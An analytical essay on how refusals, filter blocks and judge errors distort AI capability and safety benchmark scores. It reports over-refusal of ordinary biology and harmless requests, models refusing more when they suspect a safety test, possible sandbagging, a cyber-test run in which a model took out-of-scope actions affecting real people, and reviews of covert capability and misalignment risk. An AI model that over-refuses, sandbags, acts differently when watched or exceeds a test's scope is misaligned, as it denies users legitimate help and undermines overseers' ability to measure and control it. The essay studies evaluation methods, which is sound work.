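A model that refuses 12% of questions and gets 80% of the rest right scores 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704. That puts it below a model that answers everything and gets 74% right, but it may still be the more capable of the two. Let *b* be the share of the refused questions that it would have got right. Had it answered everything, its score would have been

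(1 − *r*) · *a* + *r* · *b*

Since *b* is between 0 and 1, this score is between 0.704 and 0.824. The two models would tie if *b* were (0.74 − 0.704) / 0.12 = 0.30. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives a *b* of about 0.25, so the cautious model would need to do only slightly better than guessing on the refused questions to score higher than the other model.

The gap between the bounds always equals the refusal rate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, so its bounds are 66.6 points apart.

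Scoring a refusal as zero is fair for some purposes. A person who gets a refusal has no answer, so (1 − *r*)*a* is a reasonable estimate of how useful a product is to people who ask that kind of question. In their test of questions with defective documents, Muhamed and colleagues give a needless refusal a factuality score of 0 and also report the refusal rate. The score is misleading when people read it as a measure of what the model would get right if it answered.

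### Why dropping the refused questions doesn't repair the score

A tester could leave out the refused questions and report *a*, which is 0.80 in the example. This is accurate only if the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others (*b* = *a*). But models don't refuse at random, and on a biology test they mostly refuse questions about subjects like pathogens and toxins, which may be harder or easier than the rest. If the model would have got 40% of the refused questions right, its full score would be 0.752, and dropping them overstates its ability by almost 5 points. If it would have got 95% right, its full score would be 0.818, and dropping them understates its ability.

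Dropping refusals also means scoring each model on a different set of questions. *Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts* (2026) uses a biology benchmark that sorts requests into tiers of risk. The benchmark is called RefusalBench, but it is separate from Muhamed and colleagues' test of the same name. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model, but its refusals barely distinguished between the tiers. Grok 4.20 distinguished between them better than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. Dropping refusals probably distorts the score of a model like Kimi least, because the remaining questions still resemble the whole test. A model that refuses only the dangerous questions is scored only on harmless biology.

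The tester could instead compare models only on the questions that all of them answered. That is fairer, but it removes most of the hazardous questions, which are the reason for running a dangerous-capability test.

Tests of social bias provide the best-documented example of what dropping refusals can hide. Researchers often discard refusals before scoring these tests. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about something like renting a room to the person, and others asked what action to take. Llama 3.1 8B produced all 154 confirmed refusals. On the prompts about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 that mentioned North Koreans and 20 of 60 that mentioned Americans, a ratio of 2.15. On the prompts about actions, it refused 58 and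 33, a ratio of 1.76. An audit that discards refusals can't detect this difference.

Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and ran them through seven scoring tools, including word lists and AI judges, but none identified the unequal refusals. The more discerning judges mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so including refusals made the model's treatment of the group it refused more often look fairer.

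The formula for capability scores explains the size of this effect. If refusals count as unbiased, each group's bias rate is multiplied by the share of its prompts that the models answered. On the questions about feelings, the three models together answered 137 of 180 prompts about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans, so the ratio between the groups should be multiplied by 137/160, or 0.86. One judge had flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, so the new ratio should be 2.04. The actual ratio was 2.03, although this judge flagged a few of the refusals.

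A search for phrases such as "I can't" missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe, all of them on prompts about North Koreans. Correcting this raised the ratio on the action prompts from 1.15 to 1.76. One word list seemed to reflect the unequal refusals, but only because it included "can" and counted the "can" in "can't" as a match.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers the models gave. All the refusals came from one small model, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is. But the recommendation doesn't depend on how common it is, and it would work equally well for capability tests, where it means publishing *r* and *a* as well as their combined score.

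### Losses in security, biology and chemistry

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any real gap between their scores must come from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's results that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss, even though the tasks weren't about cybersecurity.

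That figure doesn't show how many tasks the safeguards blocked. Suppose Mythos would have solved 80% of the blocked tasks. If a blocked task scores zero, a loss of 5.1 points means the safeguards blocked about 6% of all tasks. But if a weaker model takes over, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, each block lowers the score by less. If the substitute solves 60% of the blocked tasks, the same loss would mean the safeguards blocked about a quarter of all tasks.

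People have already mistaken a change in blocking for a change in ability. According to paddo, many users decided in July 2026 that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, but outside testers then showed that its weights were the same and a classifier was diverting the hardest tasks. Constantin reports that a month later Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept those on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A general biology test run before and after that cut might show a large improvement with no change in the model, while a virology test might show little improvement.

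*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) includes a test of how models respond to requests about controlled substances and chemical weapons. Muse Spark 1.1 consistently refused at high reasoning effort. GPT-Rosalind, which has lowered guardrails and restricted availability, refused much less. If a test of chemical knowledge used requests like these and marked refusals as wrong, Muse Spark would score close to zero however much chemistry it knew.

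Models also refused about four percentage points more often at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. Extra reasoning usually makes answers more accurate, so the two effects can push the score in opposite directions. If accuracy on answered questions rose from 0.80 to 0.82 while refusals rose from 8% to 12%, the score would fall from 0.736 to 0.722, and the model would look worse at chemistry although its answers had improved. The notation used for a molecule also changed how often models refused, by about 7 points for chemical-warfare agents in one comparison.

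### Testing a version that will try

Developers who test for dangerous capabilities usually try to remove whatever would make the model refuse. Anthropic found that its expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons were all prone to "refusal-based underperformance", so it took several of the published scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The system card's summary contradicts this, describing all of these tests as run on the final snapshot.

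Small refusal rates matter when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on either of its two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. If refused runs scored zero, a refusal rate of 1.3% would lower a score of 0.81 to below 0.80.

A model can still refuse requests after the filters around it are removed, because it has also been trained to refuse. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards and reflecting the model's underlying capabilities, but also reports that Mythos refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A capability score from Mythos can therefore include refusals, whereas a score from a helpful-only version should include very few. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest pair of models.

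Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without the safeguards they are released with as standard practice in cybersecurity testing. This gives a cleaner measure of capability but can make the test more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, switched off the cyber safeguards for a test of Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The safeguards might not have prevented this, but the incident shows that a capability test can also expose a disposition the testers weren't looking for.

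Evaluators who can't get a helpful-only model can report refusals separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) leaves refused runs out of its pass rate and publishes a refusal rate next to it. It counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider. The pass rate still has the selection problem, but readers can see how much of the test is missing and calculate bounds on the full pass rate.

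To do this, evaluators have to decide which replies are refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates replies in which a model says it can't carry out an action from refusals on safety grounds. A reply can belong to both categories, and the study reports the overlap. In a capability test, a model that only says it can't do the task has failed it, so the reply should count as a wrong answer. Counting such replies as refusals would make *r* too high and, if the tester drops refusals, would also make the model's score too high.

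### What a helpful-only model leaves uncertain

A helpful-only version is trained differently from the released model, and the difference may affect more than refusal. Experts who worked with the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 found that it made overoptimistic plans, invented figures and made scaling errors. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the released model too, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. If so, tests of the helpful-only version could underestimate how dangerous the released model would be if someone got past its refusals.

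It could also be out of date. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative, but training continued afterwards and may have improved the model's biology.

Helpful-only models don't always try either. Anthropic found that this one occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though it doesn't think this significantly affects its conclusions. Underperformance is harder to correct for than refusal. An open refusal shows up in *r*, so a tester can calculate how much capability it might be hiding. A half-hearted answer looks like an ordinary mistake and lowers *a*, so the bounds no longer hold. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, in Mythos 5.1. That is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because competent sandbagging would be hard to spot.

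The most basic limit is that testing a helpful-only model doesn't show how often the released model refuses, so evaluators have to test the released version to measure that. Anthropic's outside testers may receive the model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both. Having both seems clearly best, because testers could compare the two versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty and check whether the training changed anything besides refusal.

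### Claims that a model can't and claims that it won't

A company can argue that a model is safe because it can't help with something harmful or because it won't. A test of hazardous questions may not distinguish between these arguments, because (1 − *r*)*a* is also the share of harmful requests that receive working help. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Refuses | Correct when it answers | Gives working help | Gives working help if refusals disappear |
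|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and cautious | 95% | 80% | 4% | 80% |
| Weak and permissive | 20% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

A jailbreak could quickly make the cautious model dangerous but would make little difference to the weak one. Improvements in training would matter more for the weak model. If its accuracy rose to 80% and it still refused 20% of requests, it would give working help 64% of the time.

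*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), an audit of 32 models on biological risk, also argues that real models can become dangerous as their capability improves, with no change in their refusals, and that no measure based on refusal would detect this. The audit's proxy for the ability to generate biological sequences correlated at 0.82 with how often models produced functionally harmful ones. Some of that correlation is probably built in, because an invalid sequence presumably can't be harmful. But in one subgroup, models that refused more often also produced more harmful output, likely because, according to the audit, the more capable models gave more partial refusals and were also more dangerous when they complied.

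*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found a similar lack of connection between knowledge and refusal in chemistry. Models that scored above 0.6 on tests of hazardous chemical knowledge had refusal rates from below 0.4 to as high as 0.9. If any of those tests marked refusals as wrong, the most cautious models knew more than their scores suggest.

Some evaluators have stopped combining the results. *FUSE* (2026) reports separate measures of a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests and the severity of its harmful answers. Knowledge alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses, and resistance alone understates the risk from a model that rarely complies but gives excellent instructions when it does. Severity alone is hard to interpret because it covers only the requests that the model answered.

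The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, also lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of systemic risk. The ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks is a capability, and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways is a propensity. Under this division, a refusal rate is evidence about a model's propensity and can't establish that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

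To show that a model can't do something, evaluators need to try hard to get it to succeed, which includes removing its refusals, giving it good tools and having experts use it. Repeated failures support the claim only to the extent that evaluators tried hard enough, and one clear success refutes it. Evaluators also have to test the claim again whenever the model improves.

A claim that a model won't do something is about frequency, so testing it requires many trials under realistic and hostile conditions. Suppose a model refuses all of *n* harmful requests. The highest compliance rate *p* still plausible at the 95% level satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A perfect record on 1,000 requests is compatible with a compliance rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests. This assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but people who want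 harmful help will look for requests unlike those in the test.

Anthropic's biology tests on Mythos 5.2 are an example of evidence for inability. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought their task, on viruses that infect bacteria, would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found subtle but pervasive failures of judgement in the model's work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it. The complaint is fair, because a claim of inability is hard to test if nobody has specified what would count against it.

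### A low-risk judgement that rests on limited capability

The same distinction matters for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that other measures would probably limit the damage. Covert capabilities are those a model would need to act against its developers without being caught, and misalignment here means a disposition to do so.

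METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. In effect, they accepted the claim that the models couldn't cause a catastrophe and withheld judgement on whether they would. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

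This kind of judgement can go out of date quickly. Mythos 5.1, released in September, showed somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models. Anthropic doesn't think this raised the level of risk, but the stronger capabilities do weaken the premise that mattered most to METR.

Capability claims can also be disputed for reasons that have little to do with refusals. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review with much greater access to private data, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating research. Anthropic says it hasn't seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the speed-up of AI research inside the company at about 1.9 times and possibly as much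 as 3. Removing refusals from capability tests wouldn't settle this disagreement.

### When the model thinks it is taking a test

Measuring capability and refusal in separate tests works best if a model behaves the same way in both, but Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that it may not. They gave 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, 500 times each, and searched its written reasoning for remarks that the user might be testing it. Some of these remarks were about a test of its capabilities, such as how well it followed instructions, and others were about a test of its limits.

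| What the model wrote about being tested | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its capabilities | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 79.8% |

The model therefore complied much more often when it believed it was in a capability test than when it believed it was in a safety test. A gap of 32 points remained when Zhuang and Aranguri compared responses to the same requests, so the difference is not only due to which requests prompted which belief. The gap ranged from 24 to 46 points when they altered the model's activations to make it more or less aware of being tested.

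But the model complied most often when it didn't mention a test at all, so these figures don't support the claim that capability tests make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks about testing into the model's reasoning to see whether this changed its behaviour. Their account of the results contradicts itself about which kind of remark increased compliance, so the correlation is the safer evidence. They also chose the requests that most often made this one model mention a test, and other models may behave differently.

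If the pattern is general, evaluators can't correct a capability score with a refusal rate from a safety test. They need the refusal rate from the same run as the score. Suppose a model scores 0.40 on a capability test in which it refuses 42.6% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 0.40 / 0.574, or about 70%. A tester who used the 79.8% refusal rate from a safety test would instead calculate 0.40 / 0.202, which is an impossible accuracy of 198%.

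Helpful-only models rarely refuse, whether or not a request looks like part of a test, so using them mostly keeps refusals from distorting capability scores. Tests of refusal have to use the released model instead. If that model refuses more when a request looks like part of a safety test, its refusal rate on the test will overstate how often it refuses the same requests from ordinary users.

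## What safety tests count as a refusal

On a capability test, refusing can make an able model look weak. Safety tests have the opposite problem, because a model that can't carry out a harmful task may look as if it declined. Suppose a tester gives two models the same harmful tasks, and each model refuses every task it doesn't attempt:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40% | 12% |
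| Succeeds when it attempts | 25% | 90% |
| Completes | 10% | 10.8% |
| Would complete if 95% of attempts succeeded | 38% | 11.4% |

A test that counts completed tasks rates A as very slightly safer, while one that counts refusals rates B as much safer, because B's refusal rate is 88% and A's is 60%. Both results are accurate today, but only A would become much more dangerous if its skill improved.

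Comparing attempts also requires far fewer tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these models at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 35 tasks per model when comparing attempts and about 23,000 when comparing completed tasks.

### Refusals and failed attempts

AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2025, gives a model harmful tasks together with the software tools to carry them out. Its grading functions check how many of a task's criteria the model meets, so a tester can report a refusal rate alongside a score for the tasks the model attempted. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* includes both measures for eight open models, which worked on each task over several turns. Here are five of them:

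| Model | Runs ending in refusal | Met every criterion | Average share of criteria met | Estimated full completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6% | 5.9% | 45.8% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40.0% | 12.0% | 69.2% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9% | 29.6% | 71.7% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.7% | 57.3% | 84.4% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.9% | 49.8% | 85.1% | 40% |

The two middle columns cover only runs in which the model used the harmful tool. The last column is a rough calculation that the study doesn't report. It multiplies the share of runs that didn't end in refusal by the share that met every criterion, and assumes that the model used the harmful tool in every run that didn't end in refusal.

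Of the eight models, only Qwen3-32B refused less often than the smaller Llama, yet the smaller Llama looks safest if we judge the models by how many tasks they fully complete. If it were as competent at these tasks as GPT-OSS, it would complete about 39% of them.

The strict standard for completion makes the smaller Llama look especially harmless. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, its overall score is about 31%, above GPT-OSS at 26% and the larger Llama at 24%. Which standard is better depends on the task, since a half-finished harassment campaign still does harm but a half-finished exploit may not.

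### Replies that say "I can't"

The study also sent AgentHarm's tasks as ordinary conversation, without the tools. The researchers used a judge to identify refusals, then used pattern-matching rules to sort them by whether the reason was harm, missing tools or both.

Gemma-4-12B declined 81.9% of the harmless tasks. Its refusals mentioned only the missing tools on 44.5% of these tasks, only harm on 17.7% and both on 19.4%, and gave no reason on 0.3%. The over-refusal rate is 82% if all of these replies count and 37% if those that mention only the missing tools are left out. On the harmful tasks, leaving out such replies lowers the refusal rate much less, from 98.7% to 93.5%.

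Sorting refusals by reason works only if the model gives a reason. Llama-3.1-70B refused 71.4% of the harmful tasks without explanation. The researchers counted these unexplained refusals as refusals, but not replies that mentioned only missing tools. They acknowledge that the Llama results may be sensitive to this choice. A stated reason can also mislead, since Khindkar and Povarova could change the reason Gemma gave without changing its decision.

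A model that mentions only its missing tools might still have refused if it had them. To test this more directly, the researchers supplied the tools and told the models to use them. Refusals of harmful tasks fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The smaller Llama's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%. Missing tools can't account for the high refusal rates in conversation, because the researchers had already excluded replies that mentioned only missing tools.

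The models apparently still detected the harm when tools were present, since measurements of their activations separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC between 0.735 and 0.921, where guessing would give 0.5. This fits the compound view, in which a model can recognise harm and still not decline. However, the two settings defined compliance differently. With tools, a program checked whether the model called the harmful function, while in conversation a judge read the reply. The researchers accept that such surface differences could explain part of the gap. Either way, a refusal rate from a chat test is a poor predictor of how the same model will behave as an agent.

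### Requests a model may not understand

Some safety tests disguise harmful requests to see whether the model still refuses. These tests usually include only harmful requests, so a high refusal rate may mean that the model recognised the harm through the disguise, that it refuses anything written in that form, or that it couldn't read the request.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, added the missing harmless requests. They sent four small models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then in the same disguise. The models refused these shares:

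| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Judged only on the disguised harmful requests, all four models look similarly safe. Their refusal rates span 8 points, whereas four identical models would typically span about 4 by chance. The models differ much more on the harmless requests. Llama refused every request, harmful or harmless, while Qwen refused harmful requests three times as often as harmless ones.

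In a separate check, the models could decode between 88% and 98% of the disguised text, so inability to read it doesn't explain most of these refusals. Zhang and colleagues then kept the instructions that normally accompany the disguised requests but left the requests in plain text. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, so the instructions caused most of its extra refusals. Qwen's rate rose only from 11% to 12%, so in its case the disguise itself was responsible.

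The check on reading matters because a model can refuse text it doesn't understand. Mistral refused 100% of both harmful and harmless requests in a second disguise, and the check showed that it couldn't decode any of the text. On a test with only harmful requests, it would have received a perfect safety score.

Leaving out harmless requests can also hide progress. The developers of Tülu 3 released a version of the model after each stage of its post-training. Between the first and last versions, refusals of disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, which could be chance, while refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. On a standard test, the training would appear to have achieved nothing or made the model slightly less safe, even though the model had become much better at refusing selectively.

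All four models are small, and only one disguise passed the researchers' checks on every model. The effect may be quite different in size in larger models or with other disguises, but the argument for sending harmless requests in the same form doesn't depend on how large the effect is.

### Judges that disagree

The method of judging replies can also change a result. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models with 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks. It compared a search for stock opening phrases with the verdicts of two AI judges, where a reply counted as a refusal only if both judges labelled it as one.

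For GPT-5 mini, the phrase search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges gave 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because it tends to open its refusals conversationally. GPT-5 mini refuses nearly five times as often as Opus 5 by the phrase search, but less than twice as often by the judges' ratings.

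AI judges make mistakes too. In Jordan's check, one person labelled 100 replies, chosen mainly because they were likely to be difficult. The judges agreed on 89 of the replies, and their label matched the person's on 81 of those 89. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the person labelled it compliance.

Errors like these distort over-refusal more than refusal of harmful requests. Let *R* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of real refusals that a judge catches and *f* the share of other replies that it wrongly calls refusals. Then

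measured refusal rate = *s* · *R* + *f* · (1 − *R*)

A judge with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05 correctly labels 95% of refusals and mislabels 5% of other responses as refusals. If a model refuses 97% of harmful requests, the measured rate is 92.3%. If it refuses 3% of harmless requests, the measured rate is 7.7%, more than twice the true rate. When two models both have low over-refusal, the measured difference between them may reflect little more than how often each model's style leads the judge to mislabel its responses.

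Testers also have to decide how to count replies that judges disagree about. Jordan gave models the harmless and controversial prompts they had refused again, to measure how often a model would both refuse and answer the same prompt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of prompts that it both refused and answered ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how disputed replies were counted.

Some judges measure something other than what the tester intends. Zhang and colleagues tried a judge meant to detect successful attacks, and it labelled 61% to 70% of the replies to plain harmless requests as successes, even though there was no attack. In effect, it was detecting any reply that wasn't a refusal. Their refusal judge had the opposite fault with disguised requests, because it counted replies as refusals when they only copied the text back. Zhang and colleagues list twelve faults in their own measurements,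 six of which made models look safer than they were. They suggest that errors in this direction survive because nobody has a reason to look for a bug when the results show no successful attacks.

A test for harm and a test for refusal can give different results on the same reply even when both work as intended. For example, OpenAI's safe completions are meant to be neither harmful nor refusals. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on general instructions and then measured both properties. They used Llama Guard 3 to check whether each reply was harmful and SORRY-Bench's judge to check whether it complied with the request.

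The models generally complied more often than they gave harmful replies. The two measures tracked each other more closely in larger models and diverged most in the smallest, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. As that model's training continued, its harmfulness fell while its compliance rose, so a developer could conclude that the training had made it safer or less safe, depending on whether the judge scored harmfulness or compliance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that small models' less coherent replies affect the judges. The model may also have attempted more requests as it trained but lacked the ability to give much harmful help.

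The same study found that a safety test can score inability as harm. Some models trained on multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers also gave single letters in reply to questions about crime and violence, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. Among the versions with the best science scores, the apparent rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Meaningless answers probably account for much of the increase. SORRY-Bench counts gibberish as refusal, so under its rule the same replies would have made the models look safer.

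Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a reply is under another language model, because very high values are a sign of incoherent text. Readers would then know when the judge may be unreliable, though this wouldn't settle whether an incoherent reply should count as safe. These disagreements may also help explain why Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicts agreement between tests better than a shared subject does.

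### Blocks by a filter

The judges' refusal rate of 11.5% for Opus 5 apparently leaves out prompts that never got a reply from the model. Anthropic's filter blocked 794 of Jordan's 7,664 prompts, and Opus 5 wrote refusals to another 790. If blocks count as refusals, Opus 5's rate is 20.7%, almost the same as GPT-5 mini's 20.9%. No filter blocked any of GPT-5 mini's prompts, so the model wrote all of the refusals counted in its rate.

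Filters matter even more on OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult subset of the over-refusal benchmark. The filter blocked 17.4% of these prompts and Opus 5 itself refused 6.2%, for a total of 23.6%. The filter therefore accounted for 73.7% of the apparent over-refusal. GPT-5 mini refused 25.9%, so the two models look about equally over-cautious if only the totals are compared.

Without the filter, Opus 5 would have refused between 6.2% and 23.6% of the prompts. The range is this wide because nobody saw what it would have done with the blocked prompts, and it might have answered all of them or refused all of them. On HarmBench, where the filter blocked 34.6% of requests and the model refused 59.7%, the range is 59.7% to 94.3%.

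Which number to use depends on the question. What blocked the request doesn't matter to a biologist who gets no answer, but it matters a great deal to a developer, because retraining Opus 5 wouldn't remove the filter's blocks and adjusting the filter wouldn't change the model's own refusals. A safety claim about the model also can't rest on a filter that the company could later loosen.

### A biology test that looks beyond the refusal rate

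Filter blocks also affect RefusalBench, the biology benchmark that Weidener and colleagues present in *Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts*. They wrote 141 prompts in 47 matched sets of three. Each set describes the same kind of protein-design task for three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under especially strict controls. In May 2026 they sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models.

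They measured how well each model distinguished between the lowest and highest tiers of risk with Youden's *J*:

*J* = refusal rate on the highest tier − refusal rate on the lowest tier

Zhang and colleagues use the same subtraction for harmful and harmless requests. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with clearly harmful aims, which they thought any well-trained model should refuse. These are the results for six of the models:

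| Model | Refuses overall | Lowest tier | Highest tier | *J* | Clearly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 14.0% | 0.08 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |

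Grok ranks seventh of the 19 models by refusal rate but first by *J*, while Kimi drops from first to near the bottom. Weidener and colleagues conclude that refusal rates systematically misrank models, since a model should be judged by whether it refuses the right requests. Kimi is a convincing example, because it refused nearly all the requests about ordinary human proteins.

The case against Opus 4.7 is weaker because both versions of Opus refused every request in the highest tier. Any increase in strictness could therefore only add refusals in the lower tiers, which would reduce *J*. Weidener and colleagues call the lower *J* a regression in calibration, but a shift in the criterion (c) could produce it with no loss of discriminability (d'). The extra refusals hinder researchers, but they don't show that the newer model is worse at recognising danger.

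It also isn't obvious that a model should refuse the highest tier. Weidener and colleagues wrote those prompts as legitimate research requests, and designing a protein that binds to a toxin could be a step towards an antidote. Gemini answered most of them but refused 96% of the clearly harmful requests. If the clearly harmful requests replace the highest tier in the formula, Gemini's *J* rises from 0.13 to 0.92, second only to Grok's. Gemini may therefore recognise danger well but set a different threshold for refusing. Weidener and colleagues report both versions of *J* and say that a single figure is underspecified.

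Models with similar refusal rates can reply very differently. On the highest tier, Gemini refused 17.0% of requests and MiniMax refused 14.0%. But MiniMax fully complied with 64.7%, while Gemini fully complied with 16.2% and gave partial or heavily hedged help with 64.3%. A test that sorts replies into refusals and everything else would not show this difference.

The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a refusal. Its methods section defines the main refusal rate as direct refusals plus empty or off-topic replies, while its results section counts direct and indirect refusals, where an indirect refusal means the model deflects or answers a modified version of the task. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on the highest tier is 31.0% by one definition and 42.1% by the other.

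The results for Anthropic's models also include blocks by the company's filter. The filter produced all of these models' refusals of the clearly harmful requests. On the main test, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same label, a reference to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues treat these figures as describing access through Anthropic's API, not the models' weights. The Opus rows in the table may therefore reflect the filter in May 2026 more than anything the models had learned.

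### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a company reports that its model gave no successful help with 90 of 100 harmful requests. The full results might look like this:

- A filter blocked 20 requests.
- The model declined 40 because of the harm.
- It said only that it lacked a necessary tool in 5 cases.
- It couldn't read 5 requests.
- It tried to help with 20 and failed.
- It successfully helped with 10.

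The 90% figure doesn't show that the model itself refused only half of the 80 requests that reached it, or that a third of its attempts succeeded. It also doesn't show that a more capable version, equally willing to help, could do harm in up to 30 cases, and in more if it could also read the 5 unreadable requests or had the missing tools.

To produce such a breakdown, testers need evidence that separates each cause from the others:

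| Why a result may look safe | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| A filter blocked the request | The provider's record of blocked requests |
| The model refuses everything in that form | Refusal rates for matched harmless requests, in that form and in plain text |
| The model couldn't read the request | A separate test of whether it can decode or restate the text |
| The model lacked a tool | The same task with the tool available |
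| The model tried and failed | A graded score for attempted tasks |
| The judge misread the reply | A second judge, and human labels for a sample of replies |

These records are most useful when they cover individual requests, because averages can't show whether a model failed on the same tasks it would otherwise have refused. Zhang and colleagues kept individual verdicts for disguised requests but not for plain ones, so they had to report wider margins of error than their design required.

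Some replies will fit more than one cause. For about a fifth of AgentHarm's tasks, Gemma replied both that the task was harmful and that it lacked a tool for the task. Giving such replies their own category lets readers include or exclude them without counting any twice.
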